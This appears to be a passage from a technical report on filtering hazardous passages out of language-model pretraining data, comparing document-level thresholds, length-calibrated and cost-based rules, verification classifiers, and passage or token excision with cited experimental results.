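Under the max rule, harmless text can't outweigh a dangerous passage, but a threshold that suits forum posts drops far too many books. A developer can keep the rule and lose fewer books by raising the threshold as documents get longer, fitting a separate threshold to each range of lengths, or having a better classifier check each flag.

### Tightening the threshold with length

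Let *A* now stand for the highest document false-positive rate that the developer will accept. If errors are independent, the max rule drops a harmless document of *n* passages with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, where *a* is the passage false-positive rate. Setting this equal to *A* and solving for *a* gives

*a* = 1 − (1 − *A*)^(1/*n*).

For small *A*, the result is close to *A*/*n*, so a textbook of 120 passages needs a passage rate about 1/120 of that for a one-passage web page.

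Raising the threshold achieves the lower rate but reduces recall, by an amount that depends on how well the classifier separates harmless passages from dangerous ones. Suppose the logits of both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold flags 0.5% of harmless passages and 90% of dangerous ones, as in the running example. The table shows the remaining recall when *A* is 1%.

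| Passages in the document | Highest allowed passage false-positive rate | Recall for a dangerous passage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 94% |
| 2 | 1 in 200 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| 120 | 1 in 12,000 | 54% |
| 600 | 1 in 60,000 | 39% |

With the stricter threshold, the filter drops 1% of harmless textbooks instead of 45%, and 54% of textbooks with one dangerous passage instead of 94.5%. The gap between the two rates widens only slightly, from 49 to 53 points, but a dropped book is much more likely to contain a dangerous passage. If one textbook in a thousand contains such a passage, about one in 19 dropped books would contain one, compared with one in 480 at the old threshold.

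Forum posts keep their old threshold. If the developer applied the textbook's threshold to every document, recall on posts would also fall to 54%, while the filter would keep another 1% of the harmless posts. A drawback of adjusting for length is that the filter may drop a dangerous page that stands alone but keep the same page inside a long PDF, although a model would learn about as much from either.

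### Fitting thresholds within length bands

The formula assumes independent errors. If false alarms come in runs of four passages, the textbook has only 30 independent chances of a false alarm, so a passage false-positive rate of one in 3,000 would be low enough and recall would be 68%. A developer who used the formula anyway would lose 14 percentage points of recall and get a lower false-positive rate than intended.

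It is safer to set the threshold using complete harmless documents. The developer groups them into bands by length, records the highest passage score in each document, and sets each band's threshold so that only 1% of its documents have a highest score above it. This requires no assumption about how errors cluster, because the documents already contain the clusters.

*Conformal calibration* adds a guarantee to this procedure. Suppose a band has *m* harmless documents for calibration, and *j* of them score at least as high as a new document. The filter drops the new document if (1 + *j*)/(*m* + 1) is at most *A*. If a new harmless document comes from the same mix of sources as the calibration documents, it is equally likely to take any rank among the *m* + 1, so its chance of being wrongly dropped is at most *A*. For *A* = 1%, each band needs at least 99 harmless calibration documents.

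The evidence for setting thresholds by length comes from detectors of AI-written text. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, found that scores rose with length, so a single threshold missed many short machine-written texts. Separate thresholds for each length interval caught more of them while keeping the same limit on how often human writing was wrongly flagged.

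Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested detectors without length-specific thresholds on texts of 10 to 200 tokens. These detectors average evidence over tokens, like the mean rule, so length affects them differently than it affects the max rule. Averages vary more over short texts, so a threshold set on long texts can produce too many false positives on short ones. If the expected score of human text is the same at every length, a 1% false-positive rate becomes 5% at half the length and 12% at a quarter.

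The next table gives false-positive rates for two detectors, against a target rate of 5%. "One threshold" means a threshold set on 200-token texts, and "wide band" means a threshold shared by all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens.

| Tokens | Binoculars, one threshold | Binoculars, wide band | Log-likelihood, one threshold | Log-likelihood, wide band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
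| 50 | 16.7% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 6.8% | – | 5.8% | – |

The log-likelihood detector errs in the opposite direction because its scores for human text fall sharply at short lengths. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average false-positive rate between 4.9% and 5.1% for every detector and length, although a single calibration could miss the target by about 1.7 points.

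Under a max rule, a document's false-positive rate grows roughly in proportion to its length, so it makes sense to use length bands that double in width: one passage, two or three, four to seven, and so on. The longest documents in a band then have about twice the false-positive rate of the shortest.

Setting thresholds by length doesn't correct for differences between subjects. Janga and Zhan found that a shared log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of 50-token Wikipedia texts but only 0.8% of news texts of the same length. A hazard filter could also use a separate threshold for virology, which would protect virology textbooks from being wrongly dropped. But the filter would then be most lenient in the subject where dangerous passages are most likely.

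Janga and Zhan also let a detector abstain at lengths where it catches too few machine-written texts. When they required it to catch 80% of them, it abstained at every length they tested. A data filter has to keep or drop each document, but a developer could use the same check to find the lengths at which the classifier catches too few hazardous documents.

### Checking each flag

A second classifier can add information, whereas a stricter threshold only makes the first one flag fewer passages. Suppose a larger model checks each flagged passage along with the surrounding pages, and confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. Passage recall then falls from 90% to 85.5%, and the passage false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.025%.

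| Filter | Drops harmless textbook | Drops textbook with one dangerous passage | Drops forum post with one dangerous passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max rule, one threshold | 45% | 94.5% | 90% |
| Max rule, threshold adjusted for length | 1% | 54% | 90% |
| Max rule, larger model checks each flag | 3% | 86% | 86% |

On these figures, checking is clearly the best option for books. The larger model has little to read, because the first classifier flags an average of only 0.6 passages in a harmless textbook. Even among the technical books in the earlier example, where the first classifier wrongly flags 4.1% of passages, checking would reduce the share of books dropped from 99% to 22%.

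This depends on the larger model making different mistakes than the first classifier. If the same vocabulary caused it to confirm half of the false flags, the filter would still drop 26% of harmless textbooks. Checking also can't recover passages the first classifier missed, so the first threshold should be lower than it would be without a check.

### Dropping on a word list or checking its matches

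O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters. The simpler one dropped every document that their word list flagged. The other dropped a flagged document only if the ModernBERT classifier also flagged it at its lower threshold, which almost halved the share of annealing documents removed. The classifier especially often cleared flagged posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

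They trained one model for each combination of the two filters. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25% on either biology test. In the multiple-choice test, the model sees all four answers. In the "separate answers" test, it sees only the question, and its choice is the answer it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Annealing documents removed | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, separate answers | Biology average | General average |
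|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 56.05 |
| List | List | 9.36% | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 55.53 |
| List | List, then classifier | 4.96% | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 57.88 |
| List, then classifier | List, then classifier | 4.96% | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 57.37 |
| List, then classifier | List | 9.36% | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 56.22 |

Every filter lowered the biology average by about nine points, and the four filtered models were within 1.1 points of each other. Using the classifier to check the flagged annealing documents made the model slightly worse at multiple choice and slightly better with separate answers, whichever filter the researchers had used in pretraining. These small, opposite changes look more like noise than an effect. So the classifier let roughly half of the flagged annealing documents back in with almost no loss of safety.

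The benefit is harder to judge because the reading comprehension test again accounts for much of the gains in the general average. Checking the annealing data raised that average by 2.4 points with one pretraining filter and 1.2 with the other. It raised MMLU scores by 1.6 and 0.8 points.

O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the documents that the classifier removed from the annealing data. The replacements were further documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had approved, so the amount of scientific text stayed about the same. The model may have benefited from these replacements as well as from the classifier's check. One of the paper's authors later called the choice of replacement text a subtle but important setting, and wrote that adding more general biology in place of the flagged documents had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. If that holds elsewhere,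 a developer with plenty of spare biology text can use a stricter threshold than it would choose from the drop rates alone.

The whole checking procedure, including preparing training data for the classifier, also took only 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. Running the classifier on all the pretraining documents, instead of only those that the list flagged, would have taken at most about 2.6%, assuming that flagged documents are no shorter than average. The list was therefore largely unnecessary at this scale, and it kept the classifier from seeing dangerous web pages that contained too few listed terms.

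### Deriving the threshold from costs

Holding the document false-positive rate at 1% for every length is only a convention. A developer who can roughly estimate the harm from dropping a safe document and from keeping a hazardous one can derive a threshold from those estimates.

Suppose each passage in the corpus is dangerous with a small probability *q*. Letting a dangerous passage into training costs *C*, and wrongly dropping a document costs *v* for each of its passages. A document of *n* passages contains a dangerous one with a probability of about *nq*. The evidence from its passages multiplies these odds by the average of their likelihood ratios, as derived earlier for a single dangerous passage. The odds that the document is dangerous are then about

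*nq* × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/*n* = *q*(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ).

Dropping the document is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by *C*, exceed the *nv* that a wrongful drop would cost. Dividing both sides by *nqC* gives the rule: drop the document if

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/*n* > *v*/(*qC*).

The threshold on the right is the same for documents of every length. A longer document is more likely to contain a dangerous passage, but dropping it is also a bigger loss, and the two effects cancel.

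Suppose one passage in a million is dangerous. In the running example, a flagged passage has a ratio of 180 and an unflagged one about 0.1. The ratios add up to 192 in a textbook with one flag and 180 in a forum post with one flag, so about one such textbook in 5,200 and one such post in 5,600 are dangerous. The two documents are almost equally likely to be dangerous, but to catch one dangerous passage, the developer must drop 625,000 passages of textbooks or 11,000 passages of forum posts.

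If a miss is as bad as losing 100,000 harmless passages (50 million tokens), the threshold is 10. The filter drops the flagged post, whose average ratio is 90, and keeps the flagged textbook, whose average is 1.6. Dropping the textbook as well would be justified only if a miss were at least as bad as losing about 310 million tokens of harmless text.

Like the mean rule, this rule divides by *n*, but it averages likelihood ratios, which have no upper limit, whereas scores can't exceed 1. If scores are accurate and the classifier's training data was balanced, the ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*). Raising one passage's score from 0.95 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0004 to the textbook's average score, but it raises the average ratio from about 0.2 to 83. With a threshold of 10, one passage is enough to drop the textbook if its score exceeds about 0.9992, and to drop the forum post if its score exceeds about 0.95.

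The cost-based rule therefore acts much like a max rule with a stricter threshold for longer documents. With the bell curves used above, it would drop roughly 0.7% of harmless posts, 1% of harmless textbooks and 0.9% of harmless books with 600 passages. These rates are close to a fixed rate of 1%, but that depends on the costs chosen. If a miss were ten times as costly, the rule would drop about 3.5% of harmless posts and 9% of harmless textbooks.

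Adding up ratios also lets several fairly suspicious passages count together, which the max rule doesn't allow. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, studied the similar problem of how to detect a raised stretch of unknown length in a noisy series. The maximum was the best statistic only for the shortest stretches and could lose considerable power on longer ones. Averaging likelihood ratios over stretches of different lengths worked best for all but the shortest, where it was only slightly worse. *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) likewise reports that the maximum falls further behind as the share of raised values grows. A hazard filter would also need to average over stretches of different lengths to make full use of the evidence from a protocol that runs over several passages.

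The main practical obstacle is that the rule depends on the classifier's most extreme scores. Raising a score from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases the ratio tenfold, and few classifiers are reliable to that precision. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested classifiers that screen chatbot prompts and responses, and found that many of them, including three versions of Llama Guard, tended to be overconfident. A better method is to estimate the ratios from labelled passages, by dividing the share of dangerous passages that score within a narrow range by the share of harmless passages that do. The labelled passages then limit how large a ratio the developer can justify. If they support no ratio above 180, no single passage can get the textbook dropped at a threshold of 10.

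The probabilities and the consequences of errors also vary by subject. A virology textbook is more likely than a cookbook to contain a dangerous passage, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a higher threshold would keep more of its harmless passages, which are worth more than a cookbook's to a model meant to help with medicine.

### How the costs may change as models grow

*C* is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it probably isn't constant. To test the effect of labelling errors, Rathi and Radford took their best token classifier for medical text, which already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipped a random share of its filtering decisions. Flipping one in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. At each error rate, they trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text and estimated how much less compute an unfiltered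 model would need to do equally well on medical text. This difference, which measures how well the filter works, fell steeply with the first added errors and then levelled off.

A miss therefore seems to do the most damage when few others get through, since one more medical document changes little if training already includes many. If the developer estimates *C* from a filter that misses many documents, a stricter threshold may be better than the one the cost-based rule gives. But the random flips produced false drops as well as misses, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and real misses are more likely to cluster in particular topics.

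Rathi and Radford also varied the threshold, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens in one comparison. Stricter filtering made every model worse at non-medical text too, but the trade-off improved with model size. They explain that a strict filter removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the other text, and larger models can learn the non-medical material from what remains. Even a poor classifier could then make a good filter, given a low enough threshold and a large enough model. This suggests that *v* falls as models grow. But the finding, described earlier, that large models did best on unfiltered web text suggests that *v* rises for developers who are running out of text.

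*C* could rise at the same time. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might pick up a dangerous ability from the few examples that filtering misses. They found no sign of this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, and filtering was still becoming more effective at that point. Developers now release some models that are far larger, so the question remains open.

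They also found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer who can use only one strict threshold should apply it from the beginning. When they trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one, the strong classifier was better than the weak one at labelling tokens but worse at labelling documents. Adjusting the threshold may therefore not be enough to make up for poor document labels.

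A developer can also set different thresholds for actions that do different amounts of damage when a document is misclassified. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus, but used only the top 5% to train the model against medical text, at regular intervals during pretraining. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical retraining needed to catch up with an unfiltered model from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. Training against a harmless book would do more damage than dropping it, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence. But documents that the classifier missed still stay in the corpus as ordinary training text.

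### A test with planted passages

Measuring a filter's error rates on real training data takes a lot of labelling. A developer can avoid most of it by planting passages in documents already known to be harmless.

The test needs complete harmless documents of many lengths, from single pages to books. These should include expert-checked textbooks on subjects close to the target. The test also needs passages that stand in for dangerous ones, such as extracts from the virology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used as their target. None of this material should come from the classifier's training data. The developer copies each document, replaces a harmless passage in the copy with a stand-in of the same length, and runs the entire filter on both versions.

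Comparing each textbook with and without the planted passage makes it possible to exclude textbooks that the max rule would have dropped anyway. Of the textbooks it keeps in their original form, the rule drops 90% once the passage is added, which is the classifier's true recall.

The *LongGuard* benchmark for chatbot classifiers is a good model for the design. Chen, Wu and Hu drew unsafe samples from 17 existing test sets and placed them at five positions, from beginning to end, in both related and unrelated text. As a control, they gave six classifiers only the unsafe sample, and average recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead gave the classifiers an equal amount of random surrounding text, recall fell to 24.0%. Scoring each planted passage on its own would similarly show how many misses come from the classifier and how many from the way the filter splits and combines the text.

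Unlike their design, a hazard test should leave suspicious but harmless pieces in the surrounding text, so that it counts the false alarms they cause. The amount of planted text should also vary, as in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiments. A single paragraph, a full passage and a protocol spread over three passages would be enough to tell the max rule from count and top-*k* rules. The planted paragraphs should start at random points, so that the filter sometimes splits them.

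The developer should report recall and false drops separately for each length band. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a system for making chatbot responses safer, sorts harmful and safe responses into five groups by length. It warns that an overall false-positive rate can hide a concentration of false positives on long responses. Each band needs enough documents to estimate these rates reliably. Even with 1,000 harmless books and a true false-positive rate of 1%, chance alone could produce anywhere from about four to 17 drops.

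Evaluations should also report false drops in tokens, because most of the lost text comes from long documents. For recall, they should count the planted tokens that remain in the corpus after filtering, because a three-passage protocol that gets through gives the model more to learn from than a single paragraph does.

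## Removing the passage and keeping the document

Every rule so far keeps or drops the whole document. A developer can instead cut out only the flagged passages, a method called *excision*. Each score then determines only whether its own passage is removed, so the filter needs no aggregation rule.

The table compares excision with the max rule on the running example, where the classifier flags 0.5% of harmless passages and 90% of dangerous ones. The losses are averages over many such documents.

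| Document | Harmless passages lost, max rule | Harmless passages lost, excision | Dangerous passage removed, max rule | Dangerous passage removed, excision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless textbook | 54 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Textbook with one dangerous passage | 112 | 0.6 | 94.5% | 90% |
| Forum post with one dangerous passage | 0.9 | 0.005 | 90% | 90% |

When the max rule drops the altered textbook, it removes all 120 passages. Excision removes the dangerous passage, if the classifier flags it, and an average of 0.6 harmless ones. In the earlier collection of 950 forum posts and 50 textbooks, excision reduces the share of harmless text lost from 35% to 0.5%.

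The average loss under excision depends only on the passage false-positive rate, not on document length or how the errors cluster. This helps most with technical books. If the classifier wrongly flags 4.1% of a virology textbook's 120 passages, excision removes about five of them, whereas the max rule drops 99% of such books. But the errors are systematic. If the classifier always flags pages on how a virus enters a cell, the filter will cut those pages from every textbook, and the model may never learn that subject.

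If one passage in a million is dangerous, dropping whole textbooks removes 625,000 passages for each dangerous one caught. Excision removes about 5,600. Because a false alarm now removes only one passage, the developer can also lower the threshold. With the bell curves used earlier, flagging 5% of harmless passages would raise recall from 90% to 98.7%. A harmless textbook would lose six passages, whereas the max rule at that threshold would drop 99.8% of harmless textbooks.

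### Deleting, replacing and masking

A developer can take flagged text out of training in three ways. *Deletion* cuts the text and joins what was on either side. *Replacement* swaps each flagged token for a special placeholder, which marks where text is missing without revealing what it was. *Loss masking* leaves the text in place but does not train the model to predict it.

Training lowers a total error, the loss, which depends on the probability *p* that the model gives each token after reading the earlier ones. With masking, the loss is

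−Σ (1 − *m*ᵢ) ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, so predicting a flagged token adds nothing to the loss. But flagged tokens remain in the context when the model predicts later text, so the model can still learn anything about a dangerous passage that helps it predict what follows.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used this effect on purpose in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts and masked the loss on the toxic sentences. The model became better at recognising toxic comments without writing more of them. In a second experiment, models trained with masking on documents about invented entities could answer questions about them while avoiding their names. This outcome is good for toxic language, which a model should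 recognise but not produce, but not for weapons knowledge, which developers want to prevent the model from understanding.

Masking also failed when Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested it on corrupted text in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. They replaced about 10% of training tokens with plausible but wrong words, which made the models worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss on exactly those words repaired none of the damage. Keeping the loss and marking the words as unreliable in the model's input repaired about 40% of it, because the model could then take the mark into account when it read them.

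Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose marking hazardous sentences instead of removing them, on the grounds that filtering destroys text with legitimate uses. They put a special token before each hazardous sentence during further pretraining, then trained the model to answer hazardous questions after that token and to refuse them without it. Accuracy on weapons-related biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9% in a 14-billion-parameter model, and the model refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 after refusal training alone. However, the knowledge stays in the model, and the method assumes that a company controls all access to it. The method therefore cannot replace filtering when a developer publishes the weights. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with filtering.

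### Filtering medical text by token and by document

Rathi and Radford ran the main comparison between excising passages and dropping whole documents. Their models, which had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They excised single tokens, the smallest possible passages.

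The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing depending on its context. Its training labels came from 600 internal features of a larger language model that respond to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. A token next to a medical one needed to activate only one feature weakly, so that the label could spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". The token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages. Classifying whole documents was easier, and a document classifier built on the same model reached 0.941 at that task, but it was a worse filter.

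To compare the two fairly, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of tokens, then trained 521-million-parameter models on the remaining text. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology text. This fits the earlier description of many documents in the corpus as mixed.

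Both filters became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute. The slowdown from document filtering was about 30 times. Compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters when the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, as it did here. The token-filtered model therefore performed about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model of 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one of 330 million.

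The gap is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. An unfiltered model of 22 million parameters would be smaller than any in the main experiment, so the figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. Each filter also used the threshold that gave its classifier the best F1 score, so the filters may have removed different amounts of text. The comparison that matched the amount of text removed is stronger evidence that token filtering works better, but it covers only one model size.

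Among the largest models, all the filtered ones scored close to chance on two medical exams, but those with token filtering did worse than the one with document filtering on one of these exams and on the medical part of MMLU. The filtered models did equally well on other subjects. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model described it as a foodborne illness, while a model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying and social media.

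Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model which questions to refuse. After being trained to refuse medical questions, the model trained with replaced tokens refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained with token filtering only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones.

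The choice between replacement and masking also affects how easily an attacker can retrain the model on the missing subject. To reach the unfiltered model's level on medical text, the largest model with loss masking needed about twice as much retraining text as the document-filtered model, and the model with replaced tokens needed almost nine times as much. This fits the concern that a model can still learn from masked text because it reads it.

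Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with their own models and found a much smaller advantage for token replacement. It required 1.3 to 1.5 times as much retraining text as document filtering in models of up to 521 million parameters, and 2.2 times as much at 1 billion. It also did more damage to biology knowledge. At the largest size, where both methods removed 20% of tokens, token replacement raised the model's loss on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. Loss on medical questions rose by 3.04 and 1.27, so the biology increase was about a third of the medical increase with either method. A document filter strict enough to raise medical loss as much as token replacement did might have raised biology loss just as much or more, but the experiment did not test one.

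Medicine is a favorable case for token filtering because medical content is scattered through most of the corpus. Stray mentions of weapons knowledge are probably much rarer, so catching them should matter less. Removing only the hazardous passages would still save the harmless part of long documents. But it requires labels for smaller pieces of text, which are harder to obtain. The classifiers that Rathi and Radford trained on document labels did almost as well, however.

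### Cutting sentences and lines from web pages

Developers already clean web text by deleting passages, though the published examples concern toxicity, personal data and quality. For the Dolma corpus, Soldaini and colleagues ran two small classifiers, one for hateful content and one for sexual content, on every sentence from the web. They deleted each sentence that scored above a threshold and kept the rest of the page.

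Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for removing toxic sentences. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text. A threshold of 0.0004, meant to catch even slightly toxic sentences, removed 29.1% to 34.9%, even though it cut only the flagged sentences. Models of 1.2 billion parameters generally did better on standard benchmarks after training with the stricter filter. The researchers nevertheless chose 0.4, because their other filters removed mostly different text and combining them with the stricter threshold would have left the corpus too small.

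More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus from which automated filters removed or redacted personal data and sexual content. The report leaves harm-specific detection to future filters.

*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generally cuts bad lines rather than rejecting whole pages. After checking a document's overall quality, it deletes eleven kinds of boilerplate line, such as leftover website text. From the same web data, it kept 27.2 billion tokens, compared with 24.8 billion for DCLM, a widely used system that mostly rejects whole documents. A 530-million-parameter model scored 45.45 on benchmarks when trained on the FLUX text and 44.40 when trained on the DCLM text.

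An intermediate version that cut lines but also kept a full set of document filters retained only 21.0 billion tokens. The final version dropped one of those filters, a list of bad words, and dealt with the same problems line by line. It retained more text because line removal replaced a document filter instead of being added to it.

FLUX has one more step. If cutting lines would remove more than 5% of a document's tokens, the system rejects the whole document as too contaminated to be useful. The document is therefore dropped when

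(tokens in flagged lines) / (all tokens) > 0.05.

This is the proportional count rule from earlier, with each flag weighted by the length of its text, and it has the same properties. If a developer used it for hazards with 500-token passages, one flagged passage would be more than 5% of the text in any document of fewer than 20 passages, so the filter would follow the max rule there and drop the forum post. The textbook would need seven flags to be dropped. An average harmless textbook has about a three in a million chance of getting that many, but a technical one with a false-positive rate of 4.1% would be dropped about 22% of the time.

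The rule works better here than it did alone, because a textbook it keeps has already lost any dangerous passage the classifier flagged. Soldaini and colleagues handle personal data in the same two stages, but with a fixed limit of five items instead of a share.

### Dangerous passages that the classifier misses

Dropping a document also removes the passages that the classifier failed to flag, which excision leaves in. With one dangerous passage in the textbook, the difference is only 4.5 percentage points. With three, the max rule drops the book 99.9% of the time, but excision leaves in at least one passage in 27% of cases. In a manual with 20 dangerous passages, excision would leave in two on average, and it could leave in many more if the classifier misses related passages for the same reason.

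Excision leaves in any dangerous passage that the classifier misses, which is the strongest reason to keep a document rule alongside it. Several flags in one document are evidence that the unflagged text is dangerous too, and a rule such as the 5% limit would drop the whole manual. For books with only a few dangerous passages, a lower classifier threshold helps. If it raises recall to 98.7%, the chance of leaving in at least one of three dangerous passages falls to 4%, if misses are independent. The developer could also lower the threshold only around a flagged passage, much as Rathi and Radford labelled neighbouring tokens. That would catch the rest of a protocol that runs over several passages, without cutting more from books that have no flags.

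Which passages a filter misses can matter as much as how many. *Surprise Masking* (2026), a paper on keeping private data out of models, reports that masking more private tokens generally improved privacy. But two methods that masked the same share could differ in how easily an attacker extracted the data, if one left every occurrence of a particular private value exposed. Similarly, a hazard filter that removes 90% of the passages on each of ten procedures may protect less than its recall suggests, because the model can still learn each procedure from the remaining 10%.

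### Clues in the text that remains

A model might also infer the missing passage from the text around it. A chapter that introduces a procedure, lists its materials and discusses its results reveals a lot about the page that was removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer facts that their training data doesn't state. In one task, a model trained on scattered clues about an unnamed city could identify it as Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated structures. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) likewise found that models had difficulty combining separately learned facts into new knowledge. Both papers tested models that are now old, and stronger models may well infer more.

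Dropping documents solves only part of this problem, because other documents contain clues too. Excision adds risk from clues in the same document, which are likely to be the most specific. The medical experiments are somewhat reassuring because the models with replaced tokens had read all the text around the gaps and still scored near chance on medical exams. But the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a protocol with one step missing may be easier to complete than a whole branch of science. Cutting a wide margin around each flagged passage would remove the closest clues while losing little text. A margin of two passages on each side would remove only four more passages from the altered textbook.

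If passages are hazardous only in combination, excision misses the hazard, as does every aggregation rule, unless the classifier happens to flag one of them. The max rule then drops the whole document, while excision removes only the flagged passage and leaves the others for the model to connect. A developer worried about such documents needs a classifier that scores longer stretches of text, and should drop the whole of any stretch it flags.

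### Whether gaps harm training

Cutting text out of the middle of a document leaves sentences that refer to something the model has not read, but the evidence suggests that this does little harm. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues trained one comparison model on Reddit posts with the toxic and possibly toxic sentences deleted, which removed more than half of the text. On unseen non-toxic posts, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 17.19, compared with 17.41 for the model trained normally on the complete posts, so the gaps did not make it worse. On ordinary text, the two scored 10.82 and 10.83.

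Glarou and Jaggi found that replacing medical tokens raised the loss on general web text slightly, by 0.02 to 0.06, while document filtering slightly lowered it. But their test text consisted of documents that the document filter would have kept, which favours the model trained on such documents.

Replacing a passage may be safer than deleting it because the replacement shows the model where the gap is. When Yuan and colleagues inserted 32 tokens of fluent machine-written text into human text, the next human word was harder to predict than after 32 random tokens. Fluent text that does not fit what follows seems to mislead a model more than obvious nonsense. A deletion that joins two plausible sentences could have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test deletions.

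A few extra gaps hardly matter in a book, because training already splits long documents into pieces. The textbook becomes about 30 pieces of 2,048 tokens each, and removing one dangerous passage and the occasional passage flagged by mistake adds one or two breaks. A developer who wants to avoid misleading joins altogether can treat the text before and after each cut as separate documents.
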